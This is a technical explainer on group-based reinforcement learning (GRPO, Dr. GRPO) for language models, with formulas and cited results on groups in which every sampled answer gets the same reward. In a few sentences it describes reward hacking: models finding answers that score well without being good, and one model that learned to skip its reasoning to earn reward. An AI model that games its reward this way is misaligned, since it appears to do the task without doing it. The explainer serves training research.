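# What models learn when every sampled answer to a prompt is bad or every one is good

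## How training on groups of answers works

A large language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, choosing each token at random with probabilities determined by its parameters. Developers first train the model to predict existing text. Many then use reinforcement learning, in which the model answers prompts, a scoring procedure grades the answers, and an optimizer adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable. In one widespread form of this training, the model answers each prompt $G$ times per step, and an answer counts as good or bad only relative to the others. These $G$ answers form a *group*.

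### Sampling and scoring

The model draws its tokens at random, so the same prompt yields different answers. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a reasoning model. At each training step, the model produced 16 answers to each of 32 questions, 512 in all.

The main score of an answer is its *verdict*, usually right or wrong, or safe or unsafe. Where a problem has a known solution, the verdict comes from a checker, a program that compares the final answer with the correct one, or runs submitted code against test cases, and returns 1 or 0. For requests that no program can check, developers train a reward model, a second neural network that predicts how a judge would rate an answer. A reward model typically returns a *graded reward*, one that can take many values. Guo and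 colleagues trained one for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of answers, and another for safety on answers to 106,000 prompts, with each answer labeled safe or unsafe. They did not use reward models for mathematics and code, because over a long training run the language model tends to find answers that score well without being good, a failure known as reward hacking.

Developers often add *side rewards*, small extra rewards for something other than the verdict. DeepSeek-R1's training included a reward for placing its reasoning between designated tags and, in some stages, another based on the share of its words in the intended language. The training algorithm receives only the total, so it can't tell how much came from each reward.

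### From a score to a change in the model

The rule that turns a score into a change of parameters is the *policy gradient* ("policy" is the field's name for the model in training). In the form that Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an online textbook, puts at the centre of the subject, it is

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; A \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the sampled answer, $\theta$ the model's parameters and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ the probability that the model gives that answer. Moving the parameters along the gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ makes $y$ more probable. The number $A$ sets the sign and strength of the move. A positive $A$ makes the answer more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and zero leaves its probability unchanged.

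The simplest choice for $A$ is the reward itself, which works on average but is noisy. Suppose good answers earn 11 and poor ones earn 10. Each step then strongly pushes up the probability of every sampled answer, and since probabilities must sum to one, the answers that weren't sampled become less likely. Good answers are favoured only over many steps, because their push is just 10% stronger. Subtracting a *baseline* of 10.5 from every reward turns the scores into +0.5 and −0.5, so each step moves good answers up and poor ones down.

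The subtraction costs nothing on average, as long as the baseline does not depend on the answer it is applied to. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, give the proof token by token; for whole answers it takes one line:

$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \;=\; \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \;=\; \nabla_\theta 1 \;=\; 0.$$

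This sum stays zero when multiplied by any constant, so subtracting a constant baseline reduces the variance of the update without changing its expected value. The reward minus the baseline is the answer's *advantage*, $A$.

### GRPO: the group's mean as the baseline

A good baseline for a prompt is the reward the model can expect on it. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), for years the usual algorithm for this work, estimates that expectation with a learned value model, typically about as large as the language model itself. The value model takes up memory and computation, and it is hard to train well, because it has to make a prediction at every token while the reward usually arrives only at the last one. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on a mathematics model from DeepSeek, introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which drops the value model. GRPO samples a group of answers to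 the same question (64 in that paper) and uses their mean reward as the baseline. It then divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma + \epsilon}, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{G}\sum_j R_j, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\sum_j (R_j - \mu)^2}.$$

$R_i$ is the total reward of answer $i$, and every token in that answer receives the same advantage. *DeepSeekMath* omits the small constant $\epsilon$ from its formula, so a group of identical rewards produces zero divided by zero. Implementations add the constant to avoid this, and Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, gives $10^{-6}$ as the default in the training framework used there. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) leaves the constant out and sets the advantage to zero by convention when all rewards are identical.

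Strictly, the group's mean breaks the condition on baselines, because it includes the reward of the answer being judged. Let $b_i$ be the mean of the *other* $G-1$ rewards, which is a valid baseline. Then $R_i - \mu = \frac{G-1}{G}(R_i - b_i)$, so using the full mean only shrinks every advantage by the same factor, and a slightly larger learning rate makes up for it. Dividing by $\sigma$, however, changes how much each prompt counts. Liu and colleagues remove this division in their variant, Dr. GRPO, whose *mean-centred advantage* is $R_i - \mu$.

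If a group of eight answers to a mathematics problem has four right answers with a reward of 1 and four wrong answers with a reward of 0, the mean reward is 0.5. Every reward is 0.5 away from the mean, so the standard deviation is also 0.5. The right answers get an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. (Software that computes the standard deviation with $G-1$ in place of $G$ gives ±0.94.) The update raises the probability of whatever the right answers share and the wrong ones lack, whether that is a sound method or a chance similarity in phrasing.

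Like PPO, GRPO clips the update, so a token stops contributing to it once its probability has moved by more than a set fraction, commonly 20%, in the direction its advantage pushes it.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, call GRPO the workhorse of current training with automatic checkers. Interconnects' 2025 review, *Recent reasoning research*, warned that many leading laboratories were not using it. Which of these methods a laboratory uses matters little here, because GRPO's close relatives that sample several answers per prompt also subtract a group average, so the effects of that subtraction apply to them too.

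### The KL anchor and the entropy bonus

The objective can include two further terms that don't depend on the rewards. The *KL anchor* penalizes the model for moving away from a fixed reference model, usually a copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. The penalty is $\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, where the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the two models' probabilities differ and $\beta$ sets the strength. GRPO adds this penalty directly to the loss instead of the reward, so it is not part of the group comparison. *DeepSeekMath* set $\beta$ to 0.04. Guo and colleagues used 0.001 and replaced the reference with the latest version of the model every 400 steps, so their anchor was very loose.

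The anchor penalty exists mainly because of reward models. As Liu and colleagues explain, a reward model is accurate on answers like those it learned from, and the penalty keeps the language model's answers close to those. A checker that compares final answers doesn't have this limitation, so Liu and colleagues switch the penalty off. *DAPO* (2025), an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, also drops it, for the further reason that a model learning long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point. Interconnects supports this for models trained only on text prediction, but suggests the penalty could still help when training starts from a finished assistant. Such an assistant has habits worth keeping, including its refusals and its admissions of ignorance.

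The *entropy bonus* rewards the model for varying its answers. Entropy, $-\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, is high when the model spreads its probability over many answers and near zero when it almost always gives the same one. Reinforcement learning tends to reduce it. In its first runs, the *DAPO* team saw entropy fall quickly, until the answers within some groups were nearly identical. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found the same decline in a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model, and found that adding entropy to the objective with a positive coefficient helped to limit the decline. However, the bonus applies the same pressure regardless of the rewards, an objection He, Sun and colleagues (2026) raise in *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*.

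### Uniform groups and zero-variance groups

If all eight answers are wrong, every reward is 0, the mean is 0, and every advantage is $0/(0+\epsilon) = 0$. If all eight are right, every reward is 1, the mean is 1, and every advantage is again 0. *BV-Blend* (2026) states as a theorem that if all rewards in a group equal any constant $c$, then $\mu = c$ and all advantages are 0. The checker scored the answers correctly in both cases, but subtracting the mean removed the difference between "all good" and "all bad". Eight dangerous answers to a request for a weapon design therefore get the same advantages as eight impeccable refusals.

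With mean-centred advantages, the update still points, on average over many groups, in the direction that raises the *success rate* $p$, the probability that one sampled answer gets the good verdict. All the information about that direction comes from mixed groups, which contain both good and bad answers. Uniform groups, whose answers all get the same verdict, use computation and time without adding any. But if success is rare enough, the whole run may contain no mixed group. Reinforcement learning then has nothing to improve on, as Liu and colleagues note of models that never produce a correct answer.

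The model's answers to a prompt can still change when all the advantages for that prompt are zero. All prompts share the same parameters, so updates from the rest of the batch can change how the model answers this one. The KL anchor and the entropy bonus, if used, also still contribute to the update. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) isolated the anchor's effect by training on 190 mathematics problems that a small model had either solved in all 512 attempts or failed in all 512. The advantages vanished and the KL term dominated the update. The anchor's gradient is zero while the model matches the reference, so the anchor has an effect only once the model has drifted. It then pulls the model back towards the reference, whether the reference behaved well or badly.

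All of this assumes that the rewards in the group are exactly equal. Suppose instead that all eight answers are wrong, but a side reward gives 0.01 to each of the four shortest. The standard deviation is now 0.005, and so is each answer's distance from the mean. The division restores full size:

| Group of eight | Total rewards | Mean | Standard deviation | GRPO advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
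| Four right, four wrong | 1 and 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1 and −1 |
| All wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All right | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| All wrong, four earn a bonus | 0.01 and 0 | 0.005 | 0.005 | +0.9998 and −0.9998 |
| All right, four earn a bonus | 1.01 and 1 | 1.005 | 0.005 | +0.9998 and −0.9998 |

In the all-wrong group, a bonus of 0.01 points for brevity changes the model about as much as the full difference between right and wrong did in the mixed group, so training makes short wrong answers more probable. If the advantages were only mean-centred, they would be ±0.005 in this group, compared with ±0.5 in the mixed group.

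A *uniform group* is one in which every answer gets the same verdict, and a *zero-variance group* is one in which every answer gets exactly the same total reward. The two coincide when the reward is only 0 or 1. With side rewards or graded rewards, a uniform group can still have variance. For example, a reward model that scores eight harmful answers will rarely give all eight exactly the same number, and GRPO amplifies whatever differences remain, whether or not they are meaningful. A group can also have zero variance without being uniform. Guo and colleagues gave correctness and format equal weight, so if both scores run from 0 to 1, a right answer without its tags gets the same reward as a wrong answer that has them.

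Making the side reward smaller does not help much. In a group of failures, the total reward is $R_i = C + \lambda s_i$, where $C$ is the common reward for failing, $s_i$ is the side score and $\lambda$ is its weight. Subtracting the group mean removes $C$, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels $\lambda$, leaving an advantage of $A_i \approx (s_i - \bar{s})/\sigma_s$. Wang, who derives this, tested it on an agent that did household tasks in a text-based simulation and earned a side reward for predicting its next observation. With weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, the largest advantages were about the same size, and by the end of all three runs the agent succeeded at no more than 1% of its tasks. The cancellation holds while the side reward supplies most of the spread within the group and that spread is well above $\epsilon$. An $\epsilon$ of $10^{-6}$ is too small to suppress much more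 than rounding error.

Papers use different terms for the case without any signal. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) uses "zero-variance prompts", Bay and Yearick use "silent groups", and He and colleagues use "advantage collapse". All of these terms refer to equal rewards, so they cover every uniform group only when the reward is a bare 0 or 1. He and colleagues, for instance, count a group as collapsed when its standard deviation falls below a threshold, typically $10^{-6}$. The all-wrong group with the brevity bonus has a standard deviation of 0.005, so it would not count as collapsed.

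## Measuring how much training signal uniform groups lose

When every answer earns either 0 or 1, groups of $G$ answers can differ only in how many answers are right and which ones. Bay and Yearick use the number of right answers, $k$, to calculate how strong an update a group produces and how often a group produces none.

### The update from one group

In a mixed group of 0/1 rewards, the mean is $k/G$ and the variance is $\mu(1-\mu)$, which gives

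$$\sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}.$$

Write $v_i$ for the gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$, the direction that makes answer $i$ more probable, and $d$ for the average of $v_i$ over the right answers minus its average over the wrong ones. Each right answer has an advantage of $(G-k)/(G\sigma)$ and each wrong one has $-k/(G\sigma)$. Setting aside clipping, the KL anchor and the small constant $\epsilon$, the GRPO update for the prompt is

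$$g = \frac{1}{G}\sum_i A_i v_i = \frac{k(G-k)}{G^2\sigma}\,d = \sigma d,$$

where the last step uses $k(G-k)/G^2 = \sigma^2$. Bay and Yearick call this the *group-standard-deviation identity*. The contrast $d$ between right and wrong answers sets the direction, and the standard deviation multiplies it. GRPO has already divided by $\sigma$ once at this point; with mean-centred advantages the multiplier would be $\sigma^2$.

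In a group of eight, the multiplier is 0.5 for an even split, 0.43 with two right answers, 0.33 with one and 0 with none. A single right answer is therefore enough to give two-thirds of the multiplier for an even split. That answer gets an advantage of 2.65, while each of the seven wrong answers gets −0.38, so the quality of the update depends heavily on whether the right answer was reached for a good reason.

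Bay and Yearick describe $\sigma$ as the size of the update. That is exact in their simplified model, in which each prompt has one parameter and the contrast always equals 1. In a language model the contrast also varies in length, and it tends to be longer in lopsided groups, because an average over one answer is noisier than an average over four. A formula from He and colleagues, in their study of advantage collapse, helps to separate the two effects:

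$$\sum_i A_i^2 = \frac{G\sigma^2}{(\sigma+\epsilon)^2}.$$

For any mixed group this is almost exactly $G$. If the vectors $v_i$ were orthogonal and equally long, the update would have the same length for every $k$ from 1 to $G-1$. So $\sigma$ is better understood as the weight on whatever consistently separates right answers from wrong ones than as the length of the update.

### How often a group is uniform

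The model samples its answers to a prompt independently, each with success rate $p$. All $G$ are right with probability $p^G$ and all are wrong with probability $(1-p)^G$, so

$$P(\text{uniform}) = p^G + (1-p)^G.$$

| Success rate $p$ | All right, $G=8$ | All wrong, $G=8$ | Uniform, $G=8$ | Uniform, $G=64$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.8% | under 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 43.0% | under 0.1% | 43.0% | 0.1% |
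| 0.99 | 92.3% | under 0.1% | 92.3% | 52.6% |
| 0.05 | under 0.1% | 66.3% | 66.3% | 3.8% |

When a model answers a prompt correctly 90% of the time, all the answers are correct in 43% of groups of eight, and the verdicts in those groups give no training signal. At 99%, only about one group in 13 contains a failure.

Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, reports the other extreme in a one-billion-parameter model trained on grade-school word problems. With instructions but no worked examples, the model answered correctly 0.08% of the time, so 99.4% of groups of eight would be all wrong. A run of 200 steps would have sampled 6,400 groups to get about 40 mixed ones. Adding three worked examples to the prompt, without changing the training algorithm, raised the success rate to 18.3%, and at that rate the formula gives 80% mixed groups.

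That 80% is too optimistic, because Hou puts the average success rate of a whole dataset into a formula meant for one prompt. Suppose half the prompts have $p = 0.99$ and half have $p = 0.01$. The average is 0.5, for which the formula gives 0.8% uniform groups, but the real share is 92%. Any spread in difficulty raises the share above what the formula gives for the average. Hou's logs are consistent with this. In the first batch of 32 groups, 23 were mixed in one run and 14 in the other. In the last batch, the counts were 18 and 21. By then the model answered about half the test questions correctly, so 99% of groups would have been mixed if all questions were equally hard. Single batches are noisy, but the gap is far too large for noise alone to explain.

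Estimating the share for a dataset therefore takes a success rate for every prompt. Big-Math, a collection of mathematics problems, has these: for each of 215,608 problems it records how often the model Llama-3.1-8B succeeded in 64 attempts. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to each problem and averaged:

| Group size | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of uniform groups | 59% | 44% | 32% | 23% | 17% |

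When they drew groups of eight directly from the recorded attempts, 43% were uniform, which is close to what the formula predicts. Each doubling of the group size doubles the number of samples but removes only about a quarter of the uniform groups. The model failed all 64 attempts on 4.0% of the problems and solved all 64 on 7.2%. Bay and Yearick call this combined 11.2% irreducible, but the data don't establish that. A problem with a true success rate of 4.6% would still show no success in 64 attempts one time in twenty, so some of these problems would eventually produce a mixed group.

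The Big-Math figures describe one fixed model. In training runs with groups of eight, He and colleagues found that 28% to 45% of groups gave no signal, across six models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. In *Train Less, Learn More*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) found that all-wrong groups alone made up more than 35% of the total in runs with two models. The mix of all-wrong and all-correct groups changes as a model learns. *BV-Blend* describes a cold start in which most groups are all wrong. In Bay and Yearick's simulation with 6,000 prompts, the share of uniform groups rose towards 100% because the model had mastered nearly all of them.

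### The group sizes that hard prompts need

Averaged over many random groups, the multiplier $\sigma$ approaches $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ as the groups grow. Smaller groups fall short of this limit, largely because some of them are uniform. Bay and Yearick computed the group size at which the average reaches a given share of the limit:

| Success rate | 90% of the limit | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7 | 11 | 51 |
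| 0.3 or 0.7 | 9 | 14 | 61 |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 22 | 36 | 144 |
| 0.05 or 0.95 | 42 | 69 | 273 |

The group size $G$ needed to keep the shortfall to $\delta$ is roughly $1/(8\delta\,p(1-p))$. This estimate is too low when $p$ is near 0 or 1, and in one such case it gives 53 when the exact answer is 69. The usual group of eight reaches 93% of the limit for a prompt that the model solves half the time, and 54% for one that it solves 5% of the time.

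These group sizes are not recommendations. For the 5% prompt, going from 8 to 69 answers requires nearly nine times as much sampling but raises the average multiplier by a factor of only about 1.8. The larger group also gives a less noisy update, but the same number of answers could have covered eight other prompts. When successes are very rare, no practical group size is enough. At Hou's 0.08% success rate, it takes about 3,700 attempts to have a 95% chance of getting at least one right answer.

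### What still changes the model on these prompts

The KL anchor, the entropy bonus and updates from other prompts differ widely in how much they change the model's behavior on a prompt whose advantages are all zero.

GRPO usually estimates the anchor's penalty for each token as $r - \log r - 1$, where $r = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\pi_\theta$ is the ratio of the two models' probabilities for that token. The gradient is $(1-r)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$, which is zero when $r = 1$, so the anchor has no effect until the model has drifted. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* isolated this term by training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on the 190 "zero-variance" problems, with groups of eight and a penalty weight $\beta$ of 0.001. It tracked the distance from the reference model, the average advantage and the accuracy during training, and compared them with a run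 on ordinary problems from the same competition-mathematics dataset, MATH. The paper concludes that zero-variance prompts mainly limit how far the model strays, without making it more capable.

The average advantage is weak evidence for this, since the advantages in a mixed group also sum to zero. The way the problems were selected is better evidence, because a group of eight is very unlikely to be mixed after 512 identical outcomes. The experiment also leaves out the case that matters more in practice, where other prompts have already moved the model and the anchor pulls it back.

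He, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* that uniform groups make that pull stronger relative to the rewards. If a fraction $u$ of the groups is uniform and the loss averages over all of them, the reward term shrinks by a factor of $1-u$ while the KL and entropy terms stay at full size. Their relative weight rises by a factor of $1/(1-u)$, which is about 1.8 at Big-Math's 44% and 10 when 90% of groups are uniform. A $\beta$ set at the start of a run is therefore in effect larger by the end. He, Liu and colleagues warn that this could make training unstable, and they discard uniform groups.

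The entropy bonus can do more than the anchor. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single problem and switched the terms of the loss on and off. The scores are for MATH500, a test of 500 problems on which the untrained model got 36.0%:

| Terms in the loss | Best MATH500 score |
|---|---|
| None | 39.8% |
| KL anchor and weight decay | 39.0% |
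| Entropy bonus only | 63.4% |
| Rewards only | 71.8% |
| All of them | 74.8% |

Weight decay slowly shrinks all parameters towards zero. With no terms, the model cannot learn anything, so the difference between 36.0% and 39.8% roughly indicates the noise, and the anchor's result is within it. The entropy bonus ignores whether an answer is right, but it added 27 points in 20 steps. Much of this gain may come from a change in format, since the same paper attributes a large part of the gain from ordinary training on this model to better-formatted answers. The bonus alone helped two other models much less, and only in their first few steps. Even so, the result shows that we can't assume uniform groups have no effect when an entropy bonus is on, and the bonus works the same way when all the answers are harmful.

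In the same paper, training on one algebra problem with all the terms raised the MATH500 score to 74.0%, close to the 75.2% from training on 1,209 problems. Scores rose in every branch of mathematics tested, including geometry (39.0% to 56.1%) and precalculus (33.9% to 64.3%). An update computed on one prompt can thus change the answers to hundreds of others. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) shows the same effect on a hard graph-search task that the model never solved when trained on it alone. Several more elaborate training methods didn't help. After easier versions of the task joined the training set, the model eventually learned the hard one too, with the algorithm unchanged.

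Training on one problem can likewise make a model worse at others. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty* also trained a model on one hard geometry problem for which it sometimes earned the reward by stating the answer without any reasoning. Within 58 steps, the model's average answer shrank from 511 tokens to 46, and its accuracy on MATH500 fell from 65% to 48%.

Whether training corrects such a side effect depends on whether the affected prompt's groups are usually all good or all bad. Suppose updates from other prompts lower the success rate on a mastered prompt from 0.99 to 0.9. At $G=8$, the share of mixed groups then rises from 8% to 57%, and a lone wrong answer among eight gets an advantage of −2.65. Updates from the prompt begin to oppose the decline, provided it is still in the training set. If the success rate on a hard prompt falls from 1% to 0.1%, mixed groups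 become rarer still, and no feedback from that prompt opposes the decline.

### What to log

The usual training curves do not reveal any of this. Consider two batches of 32 groups of eight:

| Batch | Mean reward | Policy loss | All right | All wrong | Mean $\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every group has four right answers | 0.5 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0.5 |
| 16 groups all right, 16 all wrong | 0.5 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 |

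The two batches have the same accuracy, even though the first carries as much signal as possible and the second carries none. Their loss is also the same before the first parameter change on a batch, because GRPO's policy loss is then the negative average of the advantages, which is zero for every group, mixed or uniform. A mixed group's loss still has a non-zero gradient at that point. A flat loss curve can therefore mean that the model has converged, that it is failing at everything left to learn, or that training is going well.

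The trainer already has the rewards needed to compute the two shares in the table. They are best plotted as separate curves, because the total could stay at 40% while the uniform groups change from hard problems at the start of a run to mastered ones at the end. In He and colleagues' runs with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the 40% of groups without signal split into 24.8% all wrong and 15.2% all right. The all-wrong share is a reason to use easier prompts, better instructions or larger groups, while the all-right share may only mean that the model has little left to learn from the data. If a dataset mixes mathematics, harmful requests and unanswerable questions, each category needs its own pair of curves, since an average over all of them can hide a category in which every group is all wrong.

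Both shares should come from the verdicts, and a third curve, the share of zero-variance groups, should come from the total rewards. The difference between the uniform share and the zero-variance share is the share of groups in which side rewards alone decide what the model learns, except for a small error from the rare mixed groups whose totals tie. Logging the size of the gradient from the rewards separately from that of the KL and entropy terms is also useful, because the overall gradient can look normal when the rewards contribute almost nothing to it.

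### Two correlations with performance

He and colleagues turned the share of groups without signal into a measure, the *Advantage Collapse Rate*. For a batch of $N$ groups with standard deviations $\sigma_1, \dots, \sigma_N$, it is

$$\mathrm{ACR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[\sigma_j < \tau],$$

where $\tau$ is the tiny threshold mentioned earlier. It combines all-right and all-wrong groups, and it misses those that a side reward has spread apart. He and colleagues trained 245 configurations: five model sizes, seven levels of problem difficulty and seven group sizes. The average ACR over the first 100 steps correlated with final accuracy on MATH-500 at $r = -0.785$. A straight-line fit, $51.4 - 29.6 \times \mathrm{ACR}$, explained 62% of the variance in accuracy (in percent).

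As an early warning this is useful, but it does not show that collapse caused the poor results. The three things that varied between configurations can each affect both quantities. A small model fails more often, which produces more all-wrong groups, and it would also end with a lower score if every group were mixed. He and colleagues' main experiment, where difficulty and group size were constant, shows how much the model itself matters:

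| Model | ACR | MATH-500 before training | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.37 | 28.0% | 36.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 0.35 | 63.0% | 68.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.40 | 31.8% | 58.6% |

The first two models have nearly the same ACR but finish 32 points apart, about the same gap as at the start. The third has the highest ACR and gains the most. A more informative analysis would test whether early ACR still predicts the outcome among runs with the same model and starting accuracy.

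Zhang and colleagues report a stronger correlation, −0.86, between the share of all-wrong groups and test performance, but it is based on much less data. They compared a stronger and a weaker version of GRPO at a series of checkpoints and divided each version's test score by the better of the two scores at that checkpoint. Successive checkpoints of one run resemble each other, so the data points are far from independent, and the correlation essentially reflects one difference between two runs. Any other consistent difference between the two versions would also have correlated with the scores. The causation may also run the other way, because a model that has become better at mathematics will get all eight answers wrong on fewer training problems.

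Settling the question requires an experiment that changes only what the uniform groups contribute and keeps the model, prompts and number of sampled answers the same. He and colleagues come close with a remedy that adds artificial rewards to the comparison in such groups. It raised accuracy when applied only to all-wrong groups, and raised it by less when applied only to all-right groups. This is better evidence than either correlation that the lost signal matters, but the remedy also adds a training signal of its own, so the gain does not measure the loss exactly.

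## Deciding whether to divide by the standard deviation

Dr. GRPO omits GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation because the division gives more weight in the update to questions the model answers correctly almost always or almost never, where the standard deviation is small. Liu and colleagues call this *question-level difficulty bias*. The effect is small with rewards of 0 and 1 and groups of eight, but with graded rewards it can be very large, and it then reflects noise more than difficulty.

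### Rewards of 0 or 1

The expected update shows what the division changes. Over all possible answers, the gradient $v = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ averages to zero, and the reward times $v$ averages to $\nabla p$, the direction that raises the success rate. Right answers therefore have an average $v$ of $\nabla p / p$ and wrong ones $-\nabla p/(1-p)$, so the contrast between them averages $\nabla p/(p(1-p))$. The update multiplies this contrast by $\sigma^2$ with mean-centred advantages and by $\sigma$ in GRPO. Averaged over groups,

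$$\mathbb{E}[g_{\text{centred}}] = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]}{p(1-p)}\,\nabla p = \frac{G-1}{G}\,\nabla p, \qquad \mathbb{E}[g_{\text{GRPO}}] = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma]}{p(1-p)}\,\nabla p \;\approx\; \frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}\,\nabla p,$$

where the approximation holds for large groups.

The updates with and without the division both point along $\nabla p$. Yang, Du and colleagues (2026) prove this in *GradAlign* for any group of two or more answers, ignoring clipping and the KL anchor. So with 0/1 rewards, the division changes how much weight a prompt gets relative to the others, but not what the model learns from it on average.

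The extra weight $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ is 2 for a prompt with a success rate of 50% and about 10 for one at 1% or 99%. It is the derivative of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, so, as Bay and Yearick explain, GRPO with large groups maximizes the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ over the prompts, while Dr. GRPO maximizes the average success rate. Raising one prompt's success rate from 1% to 2% adds as much to the average success rate as raising another's from 50% to 51%. It adds 4.2 times as much to the arcsine objective, and so does going from 98% to 99%. With the success rates in Big-Math, switching from the average success rate to the arcsine objective increases the share of the weight on extreme prompts from 13.9% to 24.7%.

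Lopsided groups still have a smaller multiplier than even splits in GRPO. With one right answer in eight, the multiplier is two-thirds of an even split's under GRPO and 44% under mean-centring alone. GRPO favours extreme prompts only compared with an objective that counts every percentage point of accuracy equally.

With groups of practical size, even this comparison overstates the difference. The standard deviation of a mixed group can't fall below $\sqrt{G-1}/G$, its value when a single answer differs from the rest, and it can't exceed 1/2. The factor $1/\sigma$ therefore varies across mixed groups by at most

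$$\frac{G}{2\sqrt{G-1}},$$

which is 1.51 for groups of eight, the figure Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) give in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*. It is 2.07 for groups of 16 and 4.03 for groups of 64. A prompt with a 1% success rate yields few mixed groups, and nearly all of them contain exactly one right answer, so GRPO divides by 0.33, not by the 0.10 that the large-group formula implies. The average extra weight, relative to a prompt with a 50% success rate, is then:

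| Success rate | Very large groups | Groups of eight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 1.67 | 1.25 |
| 0.05 or 0.95 | 2.29 | 1.33 |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 5.03 | 1.41 |

Two experiments with groups of eight fit this. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a four-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with 0/1 rewards. Averaged over four competitions, the model solved 23.40% of problems on the first try when they divided by the standard deviation and 23.50% when they didn't. They attribute the similar results to a checker's verdicts being free of noise, but the narrow range of $1/\sigma$ would be enough to explain them.

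Li, Jiang and colleagues trained models to recommend films, books and music, with a reward of 0 or 1 for each title in a list. In ten settings, they compared dividing by the group's standard deviation with dividing by the whole batch's. The group version did better in six settings and the batch version in four. The difference was at most 0.54 percentage points in nine of the ten settings, and each result comes from a single training run.

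### Graded rewards: the 0.90 and 0.91 example

The lower limit on $\sigma$ disappears once rewards can take any value. Suppose a reward model scores seven answers at 0.90 and the eighth at 0.91:

| Group of eight | Standard deviation | GRPO advantages | Mean-centred advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven score 0, one scores 1 | 0.331 | −0.38 and +2.65 | −0.125 and +0.875 |
| Seven score 0.90, one scores 0.91 | 0.0033 | −0.38 and +2.65 | −0.00125 and +0.00875 |

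In the first group, the highest-scoring answer may be the only correct solution among eight attempts. In the second, all eight answers are about equally good, and the highest-scoring one may have received its extra 0.01 of reward for a phrase that the reward model happens to score higher. GRPO raises the probability of both by the same amount, because after dividing by the standard deviation only the relative distances between rewards within a group matter. The weight of a side reward cancels in a group of failures for the same reason, and the size of a penalty for wrong answers can cancel too.

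Many reward models learn from pairs of answers, so the gaps between their scores have a definite meaning, which dividing by the standard deviation removes. In the usual Bradley–Terry model, a gap of $\Delta$ means a judge would prefer the higher-scoring answer with probability $1/(1+e^{-\Delta})$. This probability is 50.25% for a gap of 0.01 and 99.3% for a gap of 5.

The constant $\epsilon$ in the denominator rarely helps. It multiplies the advantages by $\sigma/(\sigma+\epsilon)$, so it halves them when it equals $\sigma$, which is 0.0033 in the example. The common value of $10^{-6}$ leaves the odd answer's advantage at 2.65, and the $10^{-4}$ that Li, Jiang and colleagues use lowers it only to 2.57. With $10^{-6}$, the gap between the scores would have to shrink from 0.01 to 0.000003 before the advantage fell by half. Some versions instead add $\epsilon$ to the variance, under the square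 root, where $10^{-6}$ has a noticeable effect once $\sigma$ is down to about 0.001.

A much larger constant is a compromise between dividing and not dividing. With $\epsilon = 0.03$, the odd answer's advantage falls to 0.26 in the second group but only to 2.43 in the first.

Dividing by the standard deviation loses the most information in groups of two. Two different scores are each one standard deviation from their mean, so the advantages are always +1 and −1, and the size of the difference is lost. Yang and colleagues use this to show that with graded rewards the division can change the direction of the update as well as its size. Their example has three equally likely answers with rewards of 0, 1 and 3. The answer with a reward of 1 is below the average of 4/3, so a correct update makes it less likely. But in groups of two, it is paired with the worst answer as often as with the best,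 so its advantage averages zero.

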